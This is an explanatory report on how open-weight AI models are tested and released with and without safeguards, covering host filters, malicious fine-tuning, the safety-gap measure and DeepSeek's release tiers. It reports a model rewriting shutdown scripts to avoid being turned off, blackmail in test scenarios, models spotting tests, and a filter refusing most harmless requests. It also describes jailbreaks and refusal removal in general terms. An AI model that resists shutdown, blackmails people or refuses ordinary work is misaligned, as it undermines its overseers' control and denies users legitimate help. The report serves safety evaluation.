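Two evaluations in 2026 compared guarded and unguarded versions of much larger open-weight models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) covers a model that DeepSeek offers both as a hosted service and as a download. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no say in the findings.

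The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. These figures measure loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. They do not measure how often the model would help someone misuse it. Concordia AI also advises caution because the model often recognised this kind of test as a test.

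The jailbreak results are more relevant to misuse. Attacks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. People who download the model lose this gain because DeepSeek's filters run on its servers, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains.

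The other comparison comes from Anzen Research, which audits AI models. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service and on Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models:

| Measure | Moonshot: filter active, reasoning on | Together AI: no filter, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a test scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
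| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |

Reasoning mode changed along with the filter, so the audit can't separate their effects. This matters most for the blackmail result, which is again about loss of control. The filter is a more likely explanation for the refusals, because Moonshot's service returned empty replies to most of the harmless prompts.

If the filter caused the whole difference in refusals, it blocked about 85% of the unsafe requests that the model would have answered and about 69% of the harmless ones. In that case, it removed most of the remaining harmful answers but was poor at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. The audit's appendix also lists different refusal figures for Kimi K3 without explaining them. A better test would keep the host and reasoning mode the same and change only the filter.

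Protection can vary between two products from the same host. CL Security Labs reported that its attacks on a model with 405 billion parameters never succeeded on Together AI's shared service but succeeded 26.6% of the time on a dedicated server. It attributed the difference to filtering by the provider. The exact rates are uncertain because three judge models classified between 41.9% and 67.1% of the same 86 records as breaches.

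### What hosts and deployers can do

Several kinds of company can stand between a model's developer and its users. Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit, mapped these companies for open models, including cloud providers, hosting services, and companies that adapt models or build apps. It also observes that discussions often overlook hosts, adapters and app developers, although they can help prevent harm.

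A host's most direct step is to run a guard model by default, on dedicated servers as well as shared ones. A customer with a good reason, such as authorised security testing, could ask the host to relax it. The guard may need little extra computation, since some guards have only a few billion parameters while the largest open-weight models have trillions. The host has to choose the guard carefully and test it together with the model, because a poor guard can block a lot of legitimate work. The host should also tell customers which filters are active on each product, so that they don't assume the model alone produced the safe results they saw in testing.

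Hosts can also keep logs. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use or withdraw access. A third-party host can still do both for its own customers. Logs can reveal a series of related requests that look harmless separately, and they allow the host to close an account after repeated attempts at misuse. Because logs also hold sensitive data, a host could keep flagged exchanges longer and delete the rest quickly.

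*Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* points out that users of a hosted model never receive the model itself, so its licence conditions may not apply to them. A host can still enforce any restrictions on use by copying them into its own customer contracts and closing the accounts of people who break them. DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how people use them, so a host of those models has to write its own rules.

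Deployers, the companies that build products on a hosted model, can add narrower limits. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the servers of US providers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One of its assistants handles about 80,000 customer support exchanges a day. Almost no customers need exploit code from a travel company's support assistant, so a deployer like this can block the whole subject with little effect on honest users. It should also retest the model's refusals after customising it, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them.

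### Misusers who avoid hosts

Determined attackers can run their own copy of a model instead of using a hosted one. In a joint November report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) said that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from a leading model by Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. The committees also described breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A host can cut off such an attacker only if the model is running on its servers.

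However, large models are expensive to run privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its official weights are compressed to about half a byte per parameter, or about 1.4 terabytes in total. Holding them in memory takes at least 18 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. If each processor rents for an assumed $3 an hour, the total is $54 an hour, or about $39,000 for a month of continuous use. Most people who want such a model will therefore pay a host for the small amount of time they need. Cost is a weaker barrier to an attack that is short or uses a smaller model. Renting the 18 processors for ten hours would cost $540, although the attacker would also have to set everything up.

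Invented numbers can illustrate how much guards on hosts could help. Suppose 1,000 people each send one harmful request. Of these, 800 use hosts without filters, 150 run unmodified copies on their own computers, and 50 run copies with the refusals removed. If refusal training misses 10% of harmful requests, the models answer 80 + 15 + 50 = 145. If every host adds a guard that independently misses 10%, the total falls to 8 + 15 + 50 = 73. Even if all 72 newly blocked people switched to modified copies, the total would only return to 145, and some of them would probably give up.

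The remaining 73 requests may be the most dangerous, because they come mostly from people with the skill or money to run the model without a host. Guards are therefore better suited to reducing common misuse, such as fraud, than to stopping a well-funded group. The example also assumes that every host uses a guard. Switching to a host without one is much easier than running a model with trillions of parameters, so a few careless hosts could undo much of the benefit.

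Governments could require hosts to take part, but the details would matter. The legal publication Lawfare described reports that the Trump administration was considering an order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Making companies liable simply for hosting a model could push customers towards private copies or foreign hosts, where requests may not be screened. Requiring American hosts to screen requests and keep records would give them a reason to add safeguards without driving those customers away.

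*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosts are a plausible chokepoint for the largest models, as long as they remain too expensive for most people to run themselves.

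## Testing without safeguards and deciding what to release

Publishing a model's weights is the last decision a developer makes that affects every user. The developer can't then rely on its filters, which stay on its servers, or on the model's refusals, which users can remove. It should therefore base the decision on what the model can do for someone who has removed every safeguard and perhaps trained it further.

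Developers used to publish little about testing models without safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek and found no sign that any of them had tested a model for dangerous abilities with its safeguards removed. In September 2025, DeepSeek published safety tests of two of its models in *Nature*. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), the tests showed that open models are particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks.

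### Four versions to test

A developer can test the same model in four states, each of which represents a different user:

| Version tested | User it represents |
|---|---|
| Filters and refusals in place | Customer of the developer's own service |
| Filters removed, refusals in place | Someone running the unmodified download |
| Filters and refusals removed | Someone running a modified copy, which another person may have made |
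| Safeguards removed, then further training in a dangerous subject | A skilled and well-funded group |

A model's test results can differ greatly with and without safeguards. On one set of written questions about biological threats, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% as released because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it beat the experts.

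### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b without safeguards before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The developer trains its own model as an attacker would, measures the result and keeps the altered weights private. The paper assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

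The study covered biology and cybersecurity. In general terms, OpenAI made three changes:

- It trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability.
- For biology, it trained the model to use a web browser and gave it expert questions and faulty laboratory protocols to correct.
- For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, with a command line and a browser. It blocked websites that contained the solutions.

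OpenAI compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3. It had already judged o3 below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology comparison used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss-120b beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin.

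The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss-120b had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals gave it no advantage. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

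OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either subject. OpenAI then released the original model.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how much gpt-oss-120b added, because OpenAI did not give those models the same training. But the estimate of gpt-oss-120b's own worst case could be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not retrain the model on the dangerous documents they had filtered out. A real attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but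 it would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

The study also provides weak evidence about data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss-120b's training data, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset probably leaves most facts in the training data, which may explain why the stricter filters in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments worked better.

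A developer can infer little about a model released now from a reassuring result in 2025. The same fine-tuning would start from a much more capable model, and today's open-weight models have fewer of the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### The safety gap

Malicious fine-tuning on OpenAI's scale is expensive. Dombrowski and colleagues, at FAR.AI, published free software for a cheaper test that other developers and researchers can repeat. It removes a model's refusals in several ways and compares the model before and after, using a measure called effective dangerous capability:

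effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions the model gets right on WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge used in the tampering studies. The compliance rate is the share of 1,111 openly dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that the model complies with. The safety gap is the difference between the product of these two figures without safeguards and their product with safeguards.

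The software can measure a model's knowledge even when the model would have refused to answer in words. For each multiple-choice question, it reads the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D and counts the most probable option as the model's answer.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Among the Llama models, accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while those without safeguards complied with up to 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in every model, each model's safety gap would be 0.9 times its accuracy, or about 0.50 for the smallest Llama model and 0.77 for the largest.

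With the safeguards in place, effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 for all but one of the Llama models. A developer who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no difference between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 405 billion.

Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily make its other answers much worse. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by about 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops for the larger models. Another method, which needs no training, left the quality about the same.

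A model that knows nothing but complies with every request could still score 0.46 on this measure, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. The smallest Llama model was only 9 points above that 46%, while the largest was 39 points above it. Danger may therefore increase with model size much more steeply than the rise from 0.50 to 0.77 suggests.

Multiplying the two scores also assumes that a model does as well on dangerous tasks as on harmless questions about related subjects. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the product will be too high if the model does worse on the dangerous tasks. They could not find a realistic set of dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one would be risky.

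The gap between a model's test results with and without refusals measures how much capability the refusals conceal, so a small gap does not show that the model is safe. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber and biology tasks in SaferAI's test, which means its gap on those tasks would be close to zero. Effective capability without safeguards is more useful for a release decision.

### DeepSeek's release policy

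On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for deciding which weights to release. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company approves hosted services and downloadable weights separately, so it can offer a model online without publishing its weights. It also tests every candidate for open release, with its service-level filters turned off.

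TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns a tier in each risk area instead of using an overall ranking. It compares the candidate with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models available through controlled services:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
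| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

A red line is a level of risk the company considers unacceptable, whatever other models can do. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that release channel reduce the risk enough. It records the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty, and how much the release adds, both by itself and cumulatively. For L2 models, it prioritizes safeguards that still work after release.

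The following invented scores show how the tiers work, with higher numbers meaning greater dangerous ability:

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | New model | Strongest closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 66 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 45 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 70 | 74 | 73 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 55 | 50 | 65 | L1 |

The new model is at the frontier in manipulation, so DeepSeek could publish the weights only if it documented a safety margin in that area. An overall ranking would make the model look like an ordinary release, because on average it is level with the strongest open-weight model and about 13 points behind the strongest closed one. Without a documented margin, DeepSeek could still consider the model for its hosted service. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists DeepSeek's other options as pausing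 the release, substituting another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability.

If the new model had scored 71 in manipulation, it would have been L2. Some of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b had margins of error of several points, so chance could easily decide the tier. The L2 range also narrows as open models catch up with closed ones. ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. This lets DeepSeek account for uncertainty but makes its decisions harder for outsiders to check, especially as it does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins.

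Testing without service-level filters is an improvement, and Concordia AI's assessment of a DeepSeek model had just shown how much such filters can matter. But with only the filters removed, DeepSeek would still be testing the model as users download it, with its refusals in place. To find the worst case, it would also have to remove the refusals and try malicious fine-tuning, as an attacker could.

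One of the policy's safeguards for open weights is contractual. According to 程, licence and acceptable-use terms cover the harms the policy identifies. However, the MIT licence that DeepSeek mainly uses contains no such terms.

DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes an ethics committee of at least seven members from teams including management, security, legal and product. Outside experts may join when necessary. Most members therefore work for the company that benefits from releasing the model. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's promises will not be seriously tested until one of its models reaches L3.

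### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released the weights of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and sound, on July 15, 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. FAR.AI examined weapons and cybersecurity, Apollo Research examined loss of control, and Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and vulnerable users.

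Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that some tests used versions with their refusals suppressed. This matters because refusal scores differed widely between otherwise comparable open-weight models, and anyone willing to modify the weights can erase that difference. On one set of adversarial requests, Inkling's safety score was 78.0%, compared with 71.3% for GLM-5.2 and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These scores are still useful to a company choosing a model for its own product.

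The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It called such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Comparing test scores alone would miss these factors. For example, the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of specialised memory, so a model with identical scores that ran on a laptop would put the same abilities within reach of far more people.

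Thinking Machines also proposes staged release, which means widening access as evidence accumulates. It could first offer a monitored API, then let customers fine-tune the model on its servers or give vetted defenders more access, and publish the weights last. At each stage it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The company says the stages have to move quickly because what defenders learn from one model soon goes out of date.

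Thinking Machines Lab did not take Inkling through all of these stages in public. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling's full weights were available at launch. Only a smaller model, Inkling-Small, had a preview first, with its weights to follow after testing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the model's release date as July 30, about two weeks later. That is enough time for some extra testing, but too little for most organisations to strengthen their defences.

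### What Alibaba and Tencent disclosed

In November 2026, two of China's largest technology companies also announced limits on what their new models had learned. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba had removed training data meant to improve attack skills but kept data on defensive tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws. Alibaba also added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

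Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, unlike those of earlier flagship Qwen models. This prevents people from downloading the model and tampering with it, but it also lets Alibaba keep the revenue from selling access, so the decision isn't clear evidence of caution. However, TechNode reported on December 4 that the company had released the weights of a much smaller model from the same generation, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

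Tencent took a different course with its Hy4 model. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reported that the company had limited the cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content. According to Chang's *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (2026), the company also wanted to make misuse for harmful biological research less likely. Tencent (2026) announced the model on November 4 and promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days". It published the weights on November 20, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

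Neither company's choice of training data shows what its finished model can do, since Moonshot's similar filtering left most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability intact. Knowing what the model can do is more urgent for Hy4, because anyone can now fine-tune it. A useful disclosure would give Hy4's scores before and after malicious fine-tuning, alongside those of a version trained without the data limits.

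### "No worse than existing open models"

OpenAI, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines all compared their models with open-weight models that were already available. Under this standard, often called marginal risk, a release does harm only to the extent that it lets people do something they could not do before. If an equally capable model is already available and equally easy to use, withholding another one protects almost nobody and denies its benefits to honest users.

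The difficulty is that every release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose developers treat an improvement of up to 3 points in dangerous ability as too small to matter. If the best open-weight model starts at b, then after n such releases the best one can score

b + 3n

If the starting level is 50, the ninth release raises it to 77. If serious harm becomes possible at 75, the ninth release makes it possible, although it adds no more than any of the eight before it. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and concluded that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

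A stricter rule would forbid any increase over the best existing open model. If every developer followed it, the baseline would stop rising, but one developer who ignored it could raise the baseline for everyone else. In the example of DeepSeek's tiers, the new model was L2 for cyberattacks because it scored 66 against a baseline of 60. If a rival then published weights that scored 68, the same model would drop to L1 in that area without becoming any safer.

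Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's newest simulated attacks, so the baseline for judging marginal risk is already high. A developer that relied only on marginal risk could now publish any model up to that level of hacking ability.

Open releases can also speed up later ones. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the last phase of Inkling's training. What a release adds therefore includes its contribution to models that others build, but nobody can measure that contribution in advance.

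Comparing a model with closed ones has other weaknesses. It ignores the protections around a hosted model, and the frontier advances, so a model that was L3 in spring may be L2 by autumn. DeepSeek's red lines are meant to provide a fixed limit, which comparisons cannot, and its record of cumulative contribution addresses the problem of small steps. Both will work only if the company sets the limits before it has a finished model it wants to release, and keeps them unchanged when a competitor releases a stronger model.

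### The case for releasing and the case for waiting

Open weights give defenders benefits that a hosted service can't fully match, as Hugging Face's responders found in July. 程 reports that DeepSeek also sees customisable open defences as a way to depend less on any single point of failure.

Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. The safety-gap measurements and most of the research on tampering depended on access to weights, and a company that hosts a closed model can decide who studies it and how. Thinking Machines adds that every model carries the assumptions of the people who trained it, and that others can inspect and revise those assumptions only if they have the weights. It also argues that without strong open models, expertise in training and running AI could become concentrated in a few laboratories. A hospital or government that depends on one of those laboratories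 would have little recourse if the laboratory raised prices, changed the model or withdrew the service.

One reason to wait is that a developer can publish a model later but can't take it back once it is released. Waiting also gives defenders time. Thinking Machines points to Anthropic's report in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Defenders with the same tool can find the flaws too, but they still have to write, test and install the repairs, and many organisations install them late. An attacker needs only one unrepaired system. Thinking Machines, which favours openness, accepts that the net effect on security is uncertain.

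Some arguments for restraint concern national power as well as misuse. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight models and calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security. Businesses elsewhere may see the same models as a way to avoid depending on American companies.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on a few quantities. Let q be the probability that the model has a dangerous ability the tests missed, H the harm if it does, r the share of that harm a delay would prevent, and B the benefit lost for each month of waiting. A delay of m months is worth its cost if

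q × r × H > m × B

Suppose a three-month delay loses 10 units of benefit a month and would prevent half of a harm of 2,000 units. Waiting is better if q is above 3%. If a rival is likely to publish a comparable model anyway, the delay might prevent only a tenth of the harm, and the threshold rises to 15%. People who disagree about a release often disagree about r, because one side expects other developers to publish soon and the other hopes they will also hold back.

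Staged access can reduce the benefit lost by delaying the release of weights, since many customers can use a hosted model in the meantime. It helps users much less if they need privacy, independence from the developer, or a version that no one can withdraw, because they have to wait for the weights.
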